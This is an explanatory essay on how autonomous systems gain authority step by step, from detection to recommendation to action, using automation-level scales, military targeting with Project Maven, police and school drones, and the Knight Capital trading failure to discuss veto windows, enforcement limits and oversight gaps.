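# How autonomous systems move from sensing to recommending to acting, and how to set limits before each step

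## The steps from sensing to acting, and the words used to describe them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Many start by doing a small part of a task and later take on more of it. A camera system at a freight yard may at first only detect people who cross the fence. A later version tracks each person across the yard, the next suggests to the guard which gate to close, and the last closes the gate itself.

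The same questions apply at each of these steps: what the system can now do that it couldn't before, who decided to allow it, and what review took place. Much of the vocabulary for answering them comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines.

### Four functions

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work that a machine can take over into four functions. Information acquisition is sensing and recording data. Information analysis is drawing inferences from the data. Decision selection is choosing among possible actions, and action implementation is carrying out the choice. A designer can set each function anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, independently of the others. The model was meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. Its main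 criterion was the effect on the people who still work with the system, because automation changes their work and can require new coordination. Reliability and the consequences of wrong actions were secondary criteria.

Detection, tracking, recommendation and intervention correspond only loosely to the four functions, in that order. The yard camera acquires information when it records an image, but labelling a shape in the image as a person is already analysis. Tracking is also mostly analysis, because the software has to join successive sightings into one path and estimate where the person will be next. If the camera swivels to keep the person in view, it is also controlling what information it acquires, and a motor moves without anyone ordering it to. Recommendation matches decision selection fairly well when the system proposes one gate to close. A screen that only ranks the gates by distance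 is somewhere between analysis and decision selection.

Intervention fits worst because it combines the third and fourth functions. The system selects an action and carries it out, and no person has to agree in between. Action implementation, the fourth function, covers only the carrying out. A motor that closes a gate when a guard presses a button automates that function, but few people would call the motor an autonomous system.

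### The ten levels

An older scale describes how much of a decision the machine makes. It comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles, where a person supervises a machine that does part of the work itself. The scale grew into the ten levels below, given here in the version by Parasuraman and colleagues.

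| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
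| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Published versions of the scale differ. *Levels of automation*, an entry in the oil industry reference site PetroWiki, lists eight levels, with only one above level 7. Levels 5, 6 and 7, where authority passes from the person to the system, keep the same numbers and meanings.

Suppose the guard leaves the desk for ten minutes and someone climbs the fence. At level 5 the system proposes closing the gate and waits for approval, so the gate stays open. At level 6 it announces the closure, waits 30 seconds for an objection and closes the gate. At level 7 it closes the gate at once, and the guard reads about it after returning. The equipment and the choice of gate are the same in all three cases, but the guard's silence blocks the action at level 5, allows it at level 6 and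 has no effect at level 7.

The 30 seconds at level 6 are a veto window, the time a person has to stop an action that will otherwise go ahead. A guard who needs 45 seconds to find and check the right video feed cannot use a 30-second window, so in practice the system runs at level 7. Miller (2005) noted in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* that a person who does step in under this kind of arrangement may destabilise the system. Cancelling the command when a gate is already half closed in front of a moving truck could be worse than letting the gate close.

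Below level 6 the system works in recommendation mode, in which it proposes an action and a person carries it out or approves it. Within this mode, Miller distinguishes "recommend" authority, where the person still decides who will carry out the action, from "approval" authority, where the machine carries it out once the person agrees. A level 4 system needs no connection to the gate, but a level 5 system does, and once that connection exists, moving to level 6 may require only a changed setting.

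### What a system can do, may do and brings about

A system's action space is everything it can do through the tools, permissions and equipment connected to it. For example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a tool for it or supplies credentials to a browser or code-running tool (Stein, 2026, *How are AI agents used?*). *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses "autonomy" only for how independently a system acts, which is separate from its action space. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, since developers can give the same model with the same tools more or less of it.

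The boundary is the written limit on which of those actions the system may take, and on their size, frequency, location and conditions. For the yard, it might allow the camera software to close only the north gate, at most four times an hour, between 22:00 and 05:00, and never when a vehicle is in the gateway. The action space is often wider than the boundary. If the gate controller accepts commands for all six gates, the software can close all six, even though the boundary allows only one.

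A written limit only takes effect if an enforcement layer applies it. This layer is a separate component that checks each of the system's actions and can block it. When someone stops the system completely, control passes to a fallback state, which is either a safe condition or a simpler controller, such as a push-button at the guard's desk.

A system's effective authority is what happens in practice as a result of its output, whatever its documents say. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) similarly distinguish permissions, which name interfaces, from authority, which describes consequences. In their example, a permission to send mail doesn't specify which mail. They also show how a restriction can be lost between components. A policy of sending one particular summary to Alice becomes a credential for sending mail, and then a check that the credential is valid, so no component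 enforces the original restriction even though each one verifies something.

A system can also have more authority in practice than its wiring gives it. If the yard's rules require the guard to close the gate whenever the alarm sounds, the detector controls the gate even though no cable connects them. But if the guard cancels nearly every closure, even a level 6 system has little authority in practice.

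### How a detector becomes an actor

An expansion is any change that lets a system's output cause effects it could not cause before, even if the system itself stays the same and no one records it as a change.

Suppose the yard's detector gives every movement at the fence line a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be an intruder, and writes the score to a log. An engineer then adds a rule to the building-control software that closes the north gate whenever the score exceeds 0.8. The detector's code and accuracy haven't changed, but its errors now have different consequences. If 2,000 people and vehicles pass in a day and the detector wrongly scores one in 200 of them above 0.8, it produces ten false alarms. Before the rule, these only added ten lines to a log that perhaps nobody read, but now they close the gate ten times in front of people who are allowed to pass.

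*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes the general pattern in AI agents, which are programs that use language models and can call other software. An agent's output may end a computation or become the input to a mechanism that holds credentials, commits transactions or controls devices. Someone who inspects only the component that produced the output cannot tell which. In the yard, someone reviewing changes to the detector would find nothing, because the change was made in another department's software.

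The engineer could have tried the rule in shadow mode first, in which a system runs on live data and records the actions it would have taken, without taking them. After a day, the engineer would have seen the ten closures in the record, before they could do any harm.

### Three ways of widening

The new rule gave the detector a function it did not have before. A system can also expand without gaining a function, if an existing function covers a wider range or gets a weaker human check. Miller's account of delegation is similar. A system of people and machines has more automation if the machine can take on a broader task, needs less approval, or controls more resources. Miller gives the example of an assistant who books travel. The assistant gains autonomy when the instruction changes from a list of bookings to "Get me to LAX on Monday", when the plans no longer need approval, or when the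 spending limit rises from $100 to $5,000.

The match is close except on the first point. Miller means a higher-level task that includes its subtasks, but a new function may be unrelated to the old ones. For example, a camera that closes gates might also start reporting drivers to their employers.

**A new function** lets a system have a kind of effect it couldn't have before. This is usually the easiest expansion to notice, because someone has to connect the function. The same expansion can also happen across a whole class of software. Stein sorted 177,436 publicly available tools for AI agents into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the agent. The share of use going to tools that change something rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, so the figures show what people installed and only indirectly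 what their agents did.

**A larger range** means that the system performs the same function at a larger scale, more often, in new places or under new conditions. The yard camera may cover six gates instead of one, or run all day instead of only at night. Copying an agent can also increase the range. Wei and Xiong point out that two agents, each with permission to make one purchase, will buy two things, so a limit on each agent does not limit the total for the task.

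**A weaker human check** changes neither the action nor its range. Examples include moving the gate from level 5 to level 6 and cutting the veto window from 30 seconds to 10. Because the equipment does nothing new, this kind of expansion can be mistaken for a change to the user interface.

The three affect one another. If the camera's range grows from one gate to six and each gate brings ten false alarms a day, the guard has 60 to examine instead of ten. The veto window is still 30 seconds, but the guard can give less attention to each alarm, so the check is weaker even though no one changed it. A review limited to the requested change will miss this. The gradual growth of a system's uses, often called function creep, can happen in any of these ways.

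### The case against a single ladder

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) criticizes the ten levels on the grounds that autonomy has at least two dimensions. These are self-sufficiency, the ability to manage a task unaided, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. The early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than self-directedness, because NASA did not fully trust their capabilities and kept a large team of engineers directing them closely. A machine with the opposite combination, much freedom and little competence, is more dangerous, and a single number cannot distinguish between the two.

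Bradshaw and colleagues also cite a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. The task force recommended that the department stop debating definitions of levels of autonomy. It observed that a mission consists of many functions that run at once and change as the mission proceeds, and that a person and a computer can divide the work differently for each function at a given moment.

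A US aviation working group, quoted by Jamieson and Skraaning in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, found that several airlines had begun with a strict hierarchy of automation levels for their pilots but later concluded that no such hierarchy existed. Pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system independently and in different combinations, so the airlines rewrote their policies. In oil drilling, a speaker at a 2014 engineering workshop asked whether anyone there found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

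Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt the experimental support. They went back to a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on how the degree of automation affects human performance, workload and awareness of the situation, and found only four with participants other than students. They added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators. Twelve of the 15 correlations reported across these five experiments were zero. Five experiments are too few to show that the degree of automation has no effect in complex work, but they give a designer little reason to rely on the predictions.

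The scale nonetheless remains influential. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces today's levels for AI agents to Sheridan and Verplank, and cites the standard levels of driving automation as proof that such scales can serve as a basis for regulation. Jamieson and Skraaning are more critical of the driving levels, which leave out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance even though both help control the car's motion.

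These objections count against using the ladder to predict how operators will perform, or as a development plan in which each rung leads to the next. They apply much less to using it to record whether a person must agree before a particular action happens. Even the Defense Science Board's task force acknowledged that the levels had served to describe what was happening in a system. For that purpose, each level must be assigned to one function under stated conditions, not to a whole system. For example, the yard camera might swivel and switch on floodlights at level 7, but close the gate at level 5 by day and level 6 by night.

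On this reading, the level number doesn't measure how much harm an action can do. A heavy gate at level 5 is a bigger worry than floodlights at level 7. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about reversibility, which depends on the action and how difficult or expensive it is to undo in practice, not on who approved it. Systems also don't have to move through the levels in order. The yard's detector went from writing a log to closing a gate in one afternoon, without recommending anything in between.

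## Surveillance drones: from watching to using force

The US military's Predator drone first flew in 1994 as a surveillance aircraft and was carrying weapons about seven years later. A crew on the ground flew it throughout. By 1995 it was sending live video from the Balkans, but a crew that spotted a tank could only describe its location to a fighter pilot, who then had to find the tank from a different height and angle.

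During the Kosovo war of 1999, the Air Force fitted some Predators with laser designators. A designator points a coded laser beam at a target, and a guided bomb follows the reflected light. The drones still carried no weapons, but their crews could now guide bombs dropped by other aircraft. After the war, the Air Force removed the designators because they were not part of the aircraft's approved program, but it soon put them back.

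The Hellfire missile also follows laser light, so a Predator with a designator already had much of what it needed to fire one. The Air Force first launched a Hellfire from a Predator in a test in February 2001. Before the test, government lawyers had to decide whether an armed drone counted as a cruise missile under the 1987 treaty banning ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. They decided it did not. The 9/11 Commission later described another dispute, over whether the CIA or the military should operate the armed aircraft and who could order a shot. Neither the treaty question nor this dispute concerned how reliably a crew could identify a person on a video feed. By October 2001, Predators were firing missiles in Afghanistan.

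Arming the Predator expanded its action space to include killing the people it filmed. Its position on the ten-level scale hardly changed, because a person still chose every target and fired every missile.

### Project Maven

The growing drone fleet produced more video than analysts could watch, so in 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to search it with software. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the first version used computer vision to pick out possible militant hideouts in footage from the Middle East. Google, an early contractor, withdrew after its employees protested in 2018. The data analytics company Palantir developed the software further, and the Maven Smart System now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield.

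The system also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and recommends a direction of attack and the munitions to use. In late 2024 the military added Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Commanders can now ask the system for a list of radar stations, for example, ranked by importance. After an attack, it can use the damage reports to update the list within minutes. An officer chooses a target and a plan of attack by clicking on a screen.

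These additions took Maven from information analysis into decision selection. It remained in recommendation mode, because officers still had to approve the strikes.

The war that the US and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 tested that approval at a new scale. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

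A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. That is not the time spent reviewing each target, because many officers work at once and some targets came from lists that analysts had prepared years before, but faster software does not add reviewers. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, said in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) that the military risked relying too much on machine outputs and cutting human review short.

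### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes an Associated Press investigation that found more than 100 schoolchildren died, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The building had once been part of a military base, and US targeting data still showed it as one.

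The first press accounts attributed the error to human mistakes. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources agreed, because the base would have been a "deliberate" target, one that analysts select in advance and military lawyers examine, and the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would have looked at the site again in the last day or two, but anyone working from the old data would have had little reason to doubt it. According to The Decoder's summary, the Los Angeles Times found that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the military's systems did not exchange data.

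In July, sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were inside the platform used to develop targets. If so, the software flagged the problem but had no mechanism to block a target until someone rechecked it.

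Bloomberg reported in September on an internal Pentagon review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, writes that the review found flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI. The headline is stronger than these findings because it mentions only AI, one of the four contributing causes.

These accounts are compatible. People put the wrong entry in the database and failed to correct it, and reliance on AI may have shortened the checks that could have caught it. The accounts rest largely on anonymous sources. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

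The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its findings. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* reports that an investigator from outside Central Command, which ran the campaign, submitted a first report in April, and that Central Command held on to it. Cohen's sources also said that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace that stage. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by November 26. In March, more than 120 House Democrats had asked whether Maven identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times, and the public still has no official answer.

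### The last seconds of flight in Ukraine

Maven's users approve a strike before it happens, but operators of some small attack drones in Ukraine stop controlling the weapon while it is still in the air.

The pilot of such a drone steers it by live video, and jamming can break the radio link, often in the last few hundred meters. Onboard terminal guidance lets the drone continue without the link. The pilot marks a target on the video, and a small computer on the drone finds the same shape in each new frame and steers toward it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. A unit might then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures don't come from a controlled trial, but the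 difference is large enough to explain why both armies want the technology.

With terminal guidance, the pilot still selects the target and decides to attack, but the software steers the drone, and the pilot cannot call off the attack once the link fails. A drone flying at 25 meters per second takes 20 seconds to cover its last 500 meters. If the link is down and a civilian car pulls in front of the target in that time, or the software starts following the wrong vehicle, nobody can intervene. While the link works, the pilot may still be able to break off the attack, so the time available for a veto depends partly on the enemy's jamming.

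A drone that also chose its own target would remove the last human step. The drone already has much of what it would need, including a camera, software that recognizes shapes and control of its own motors. A software update could take it from following a tank that a pilot has marked to searching for any tank.

### What the Pentagon must review, and what the UN is discussing

US policy sets its main threshold at this last change. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot.

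Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. They examine, among other things, whether the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions and whether operators can understand and stop it. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions or targets requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need, and some human-supervised defensive systems are exempt.

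Most of the steps described so far fall outside this review. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so it would not have applied to the Predator before it was armed. Maven recommends targets but is not itself a weapon. A drone that homes in on a vehicle chosen by its pilot counts as semi-autonomous, so it does not need the senior review either. Other rules still apply, including legal review of new weapons and the law of armed conflict. But if officers approve nearly everything a recommendation system proposes, the system can gain a great deal of effective authority without meeting the directive's definition.

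No international treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement whose members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a result. A group of government experts had until 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement, with no commitment that it would be binding. The subject was prominent at the convention's conference in November 2026. Guariglia (2026) reported in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that experts there warned that few rules exist for a technology that has advanced rapidly.

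### Police drones that launch themselves

Neither the directive nor that convention governs American police departments, whose use of drones has developed separately. A police pilot ordinarily has to keep the drone in sight. To fly farther, a department needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which also allows it to start a drone-as-first-responder program. In these programs, a drone flies from a launchpad, often on the roof of a public building, to the site of an emergency call and sends back video before officers arrive.

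More than 1,000 police, fire and other emergency agencies had obtained the waivers by February 2026, according to Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026), reprinted from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The FAA granted 976 waivers between the first program in 2018 and April 2025, when it simplified the process, and more than that in the next ten months. Some of the agencies have not yet started a program.

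Early programs needed a person to fly each drone to the scene. In 2025, as EFF (2025) described, manufacturers began to release models that can launch and find their way to a call with little human involvement, and one operator can now supervise several at once. Automating the flying also widens the system's reach, because the number of pilots no longer limits the number of flights.

The waiver review covers air safety. Flights out of the pilot's sight or above 200 feet need approval because the drone could collide with other aircraft. The review leaves local policy and other law to determine whom the drone may film and what the department may do with the video.

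That gap mattered in 2025, when Flock Safety, which sells automatic number-plate readers, added plate reading to its drones. Techdirt notes that this takes very little extra software. A drone on its way to a car crash could then also record which cars were parked along its route. The aircraft and its flight path stay the same, so air-safety reviewers have nothing new to examine, even though the police have gained a new way to track people.

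Police departments usually justify drone programs by citing emergencies such as crashes and armed suspects. A Government Technology analysis found that many flights in Chula Vista, California, answered low-risk calls about homeless people, mental health or loud music. The drones gave officers a faster way to look at any incident, including ordinary ones.

### Adding force: Axon, San Francisco and Skydio

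American police first killed someone with a robot in 2016. Officers in Dallas used the robot to detonate explosives during a standoff with a sniper (Har and Lauer, 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*). Since then, companies and police departments have proposed making force a regular function of remote machines.

In about 2021, Axon, which makes the Taser electroshock weapon, asked its AI ethics board to consider an armed drone that would let police disarm a person from a distance without using a firearm. After more than a year of study, the board voted 8–4 against even a limited trial, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). In June 2022, shortly after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing the drone anyway and now proposed to install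 such drones in schools.

The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* reports that the board had never considered that use. Its former chair, Barry Friedman, said he had begged Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, not to announce the plan without consulting the board. Nine members resigned within a week, and Axon paused the project.

The board's vote was only advisory, and the pause came only after the public resignations. Axon set up a new advisory council under one of its executive vice presidents, and in April 2023 it said it still saw opportunities for less-lethal weapons on robots. Three months later it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker that had already built devices to disorient people with noise.

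A 2021 California law requires police to get elected officials to approve their policies on military equipment, and San Francisco's police included robots in theirs. In late 2022 the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, approved a policy that let police kill with robots in extreme circumstances. The board reversed the vote after a public backlash, as Gizmodo recounts, and San Francisco became the first city to ban police from using robots for deadly force. The ban does not cover less-lethal weapons, and EFF wants other cities to go further by including drones and prohibiting pepper spray, rubber bullets and Tasers.

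Elsewhere, the limit often depends on the manufacturer. Skydio supplies entire fleets for drone-as-first-responder programs, and many people believed that it would not let the military arm its drones. In June 2026, EFF reported that Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, had called the company's earlier statements a mistake and company bans on particular uses "ultimately misguided". EFF concludes that Skydio will not restrict what its customers do. Bry was answering a question about the military, so extending that conclusion to police is an inference. Still, a company can drop a limit that exists only as its own policy, and if it keeps the limit, the customer can switch to another supplier. Klare reports that the Pentagon barred Anthropic after the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and recruited OpenAI and others to replace it.

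North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015, so Guariglia's claim that no laws protect Americans from police use of armed drones is too sweeping. But the North Dakota law still allows less-lethal weapons, which are the kind companies now offer. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes how states' approaches differ. A Massachusetts bill exempts police bomb squads, while a Montana proposal would bar local police along with everyone else.

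### Drones inside schools

A later company, Mithril Defense of Austin, Texas, did install drones in schools. Its system, Campus Guardian Angel, keeps small drones in boxes around a building. A teacher raises an alarm with an app or a panic button, and a pilot in Austin takes control of the drones. Chief executive Justin Marston described the order of force in Central Florida Public Media's *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (2025). A siren and a demand to surrender come first, then pepper spray if the person refuses. The drones can also break windows and ram a person at 60 miles per hour.

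Florida's pilot program went ahead. By August 2026, workers had put 13 boxes in Deltona High School, near Orlando, and two other Florida high schools expected theirs by the fall, according to WTXL's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus*. In October, Roebuck (2026) reported in *Could drones stop a school shooter?* that remote pilots could deploy the drones at Deltona. Georgia had funded a trial in five schools, and a charter school in Colorado had decided to pay for its own. As of late July, the company had tested the drones in simulations, but no one had used them during a real shooting.

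People make every decision to use force here, and the system has far less autonomy than a drone that flies itself to a noise complaint. But the actions available are new, because a pilot more than 1,000 miles away can now use a machine to injure someone inside a school. Florida's legislators approved the money, and the state selected the schools. In Georgia, one mother learned from local television that the state had approached her child's high school.

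Florida plans to count violent incidents, measure response times and ask parents, students and staff whether they feel safer, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026). These measures can show whether the equipment works and whether people accept it, but they can hardly show whether it stops a shooter. The Washington Post has recorded 435 school shootings since 1999, about 16 a year, among roughly 100,000 public schools. At that rate, the nine schools together have about a one in 700 chance of a shooting in any given year, so a year without an attack would be the normal result with or without drones.

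The state paid $557,000 for the first three schools. Over the summer, before it had the results or a full school year with the drones, it approved another $564,000 for the following year. Three more districts are to join.

### Is a remote weapon safer than an armed officer?

Smith made the case for such machines in Police Magazine's *Axon Developing TASER Drone for Active Shooter Response* (2022). He argued that the only viable response to a mass shooter at present is another person with a gun, and that a remote non-lethal drone is far safer than sending an armed human into a volatile setting. A remote operator can wait in situations where an officer in the room may fire out of fear. Axon's proposed rules require operators who are not in danger to de-escalate where possible and use the least force necessary. They also require a human to take legal and moral responsibility for each use of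 force, and an oversight committee to review the recording.

Axon estimated that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal police shootings it examined, but it did not explain the analysis when The Markup asked. The estimate covers only cases in which police shot someone, so it leaves out situations in which officers now use no force but might use a drone if they had one.

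EFF doubts that the drones would be safe even in the situation they are designed for. A shooter might fire at a drone and hit people fleeing behind it, and the demonstrations EFF has seen mostly involve stationary mannequins in controlled conditions. Curtis Lavarello, a school security consultant, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a remote pilot might mistake a police officer or a fleeing student for the attacker. Axon's former board members raised the more general concern that remote operators may find force easier to use because they see people as figures on a screen, even though distance frees them from fear.

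The effect of arming a drone depends largely on what the drone replaces. Suppose a police department uses an armed drone 100 times in a year. If officers would otherwise have fired a gun in 90 of those cases, the drone probably saves lives. If they would have fired in only ten, and talked or waited in the rest, the department has added 90 uses of force to prevent ten shootings. Some people might still accept that trade, but it differs from the proposal Smith described.

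Chula Vista's experience gives some reason to expect the second pattern, because drones that departments justify by emergencies also went to minor calls. But it is weak evidence about weapons, because a camera flight is cheap and injures no one, and officers may be more careful with pepper spray or a Taser.

Axon's argument therefore supports at most a narrow permission, for when an officer would otherwise have to shoot. EFF favors a ban because it expects any such permission to widen. In the cases so far, whether it widened has depended on who could refuse. San Francisco's police needed a public vote, and the public got it reversed. Axon had to hear its board's advice but did not have to follow it, and Florida paid for more school drones before it could know whether the first ones worked.

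## Trading systems: from showing prices to placing orders

Trading systems have moved further from sensing to acting than drones have. In the 1970s computers mostly showed prices to people, but today programs choose trades and place the orders themselves, far faster than anyone could approve them. Regulators have accepted this but require brokers to check every order automatically before it reaches the market.

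### What each step took from the trader

When Nasdaq opened in 1971, it was a network of screens showing dealers' prices. A trader who wanted to buy still had to phone a dealer. Traders no longer had to call several dealers to find the best price, but they also lost what they might have learned from those calls, such as how eager a dealer was to sell.

Analytics and alerts took over some of the watching. Software compared prices with their history and signalled when one crossed a level the trader had set. The trader could now follow hundreds of stocks, but was less likely to notice a change that no alert covered.

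Other programs began to suggest trades, such as selling one oil company's shares and buying another's when the gap between their prices had grown unusually wide. The trader still decided whether to trade and entered the order, but no longer searched for opportunities and rarely saw the trades the program had rejected.

With automated routing and execution, people gave up control of individual orders. Suppose a fund manager decides to buy 50,000 shares. One large order could push the price up, so an execution algorithm splits it into 500 orders of 100 shares and spreads them over the day, while a router picks an exchange for each. The manager chooses the stock, the total and perhaps a maximum price, but the software sets the time, size and exchange for each small order, and usually nobody reviews each one.

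Some algorithms also decide what to trade. A market-making program, for example, continually offers to buy and sell the same stock at slightly different prices and changes its offers as the market moves. People design the strategy, set its limits and watch the results, but they don't choose the individual trades.

A large firm may use all of these systems on the same day. It generally decides for itself when to adopt the next one, because neither US nor EU law requires a regulator to approve each algorithm in advance.

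### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital Americas was a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, received customers' orders, called parent orders, and sent smaller child orders to the exchanges until it had filled each parent. The customers, not SMARS, decided what to buy or sell.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, investigated the failure, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function in SMARS called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different part of the program and didn't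 test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing SMARS for a new program for retail orders at the New York Stock Exchange, due to start on August 1. To switch on the new function, the code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight intended to delete Power Peg at the same time. It installed the new code in stages from July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check the work, and no one noticed.

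The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, while SMARS was processing some orders for early trading. An internal system began sending emails to a group of Knight's staff that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on the emails, which Knight had not designed as alerts and which staff generally did not read when they arrived.

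After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS.

SMARS kept trading while senior staff saw large positions building up and the technology team looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made things worse because incoming orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

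In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million executions, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10.2 million a minute, though the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed the positions.

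Knight's trading also affected other investors, giving some worse prices than they would have got otherwise and some better ones. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

### The limit that would have stopped it

Knight's unwanted positions collected in an internal account that was supposed to hold no more than $2 million, but Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could block an order. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened. The tool sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy, so someone watching it had to remember the limit and compare it with a figure that might be out of date.

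The most direct safeguard would have been to compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, a check the SEC gives as an example of what Knight lacked. If a customer had ordered 100 shares and SMARS had already bought 100, the check would have blocked the next child order. That would have stopped the failure moments after the market opened.

The $2 million limit would have worked almost as quickly if Knight had connected it to the router. After 45 minutes, the unwanted long and short positions totaled $6.65 billion, an average increase of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have reached its limit in about one second. Even if the positions had at first grown at a hundredth of that rate, the account would have reached the limit in less than a minute and a half.

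A limit for the whole firm has to be much higher, because a large broker holds large positions on an ordinary day. At the average rates, a threshold of $500 million would have cut off the orders after about three and a half minutes, with a loss of around $35 million, less than a tenth of what Knight lost.

People had 45 minutes to intervene, but they didn't know what was wrong, and Knight had given them no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They couldn't have approved the orders individually, because someone checking one every five seconds would have got through only 540 in that time.

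The SEC also names several procedures that could have prevented the failure, including a second check of the installation and a monitoring system that detected the emails. These are simple and worth having, but each catches only a particular mistake. A limit at the point where orders leave the firm works whatever the cause. Knight could have learned this in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without considering whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

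### What the law requires before an order goes out

Knight was already breaking the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, when SMARS failed. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

The rule applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. A broker must set a credit or capital threshold in advance for each customer and for itself, and block orders that would exceed it. If a customer has used $9.8 million of a $10 million threshold, the broker's system must reject an order for another $300,000, even if the trade is sensible. It must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or they seem to duplicate earlier orders.

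The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, apart from a narrow exception that lets another broker handle some regulatory checks. Before the rule, some brokers did not check the orders that fast-trading customers sent through the brokers' connections. Now a customer who wants a higher limit has to persuade the broker to raise it.

The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight carried out reviews, but they were not much use. In its first assessment, Knight mostly listed the controls it already had and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" for complying, and didn't notice that it failed to certify that the controls themselves complied.

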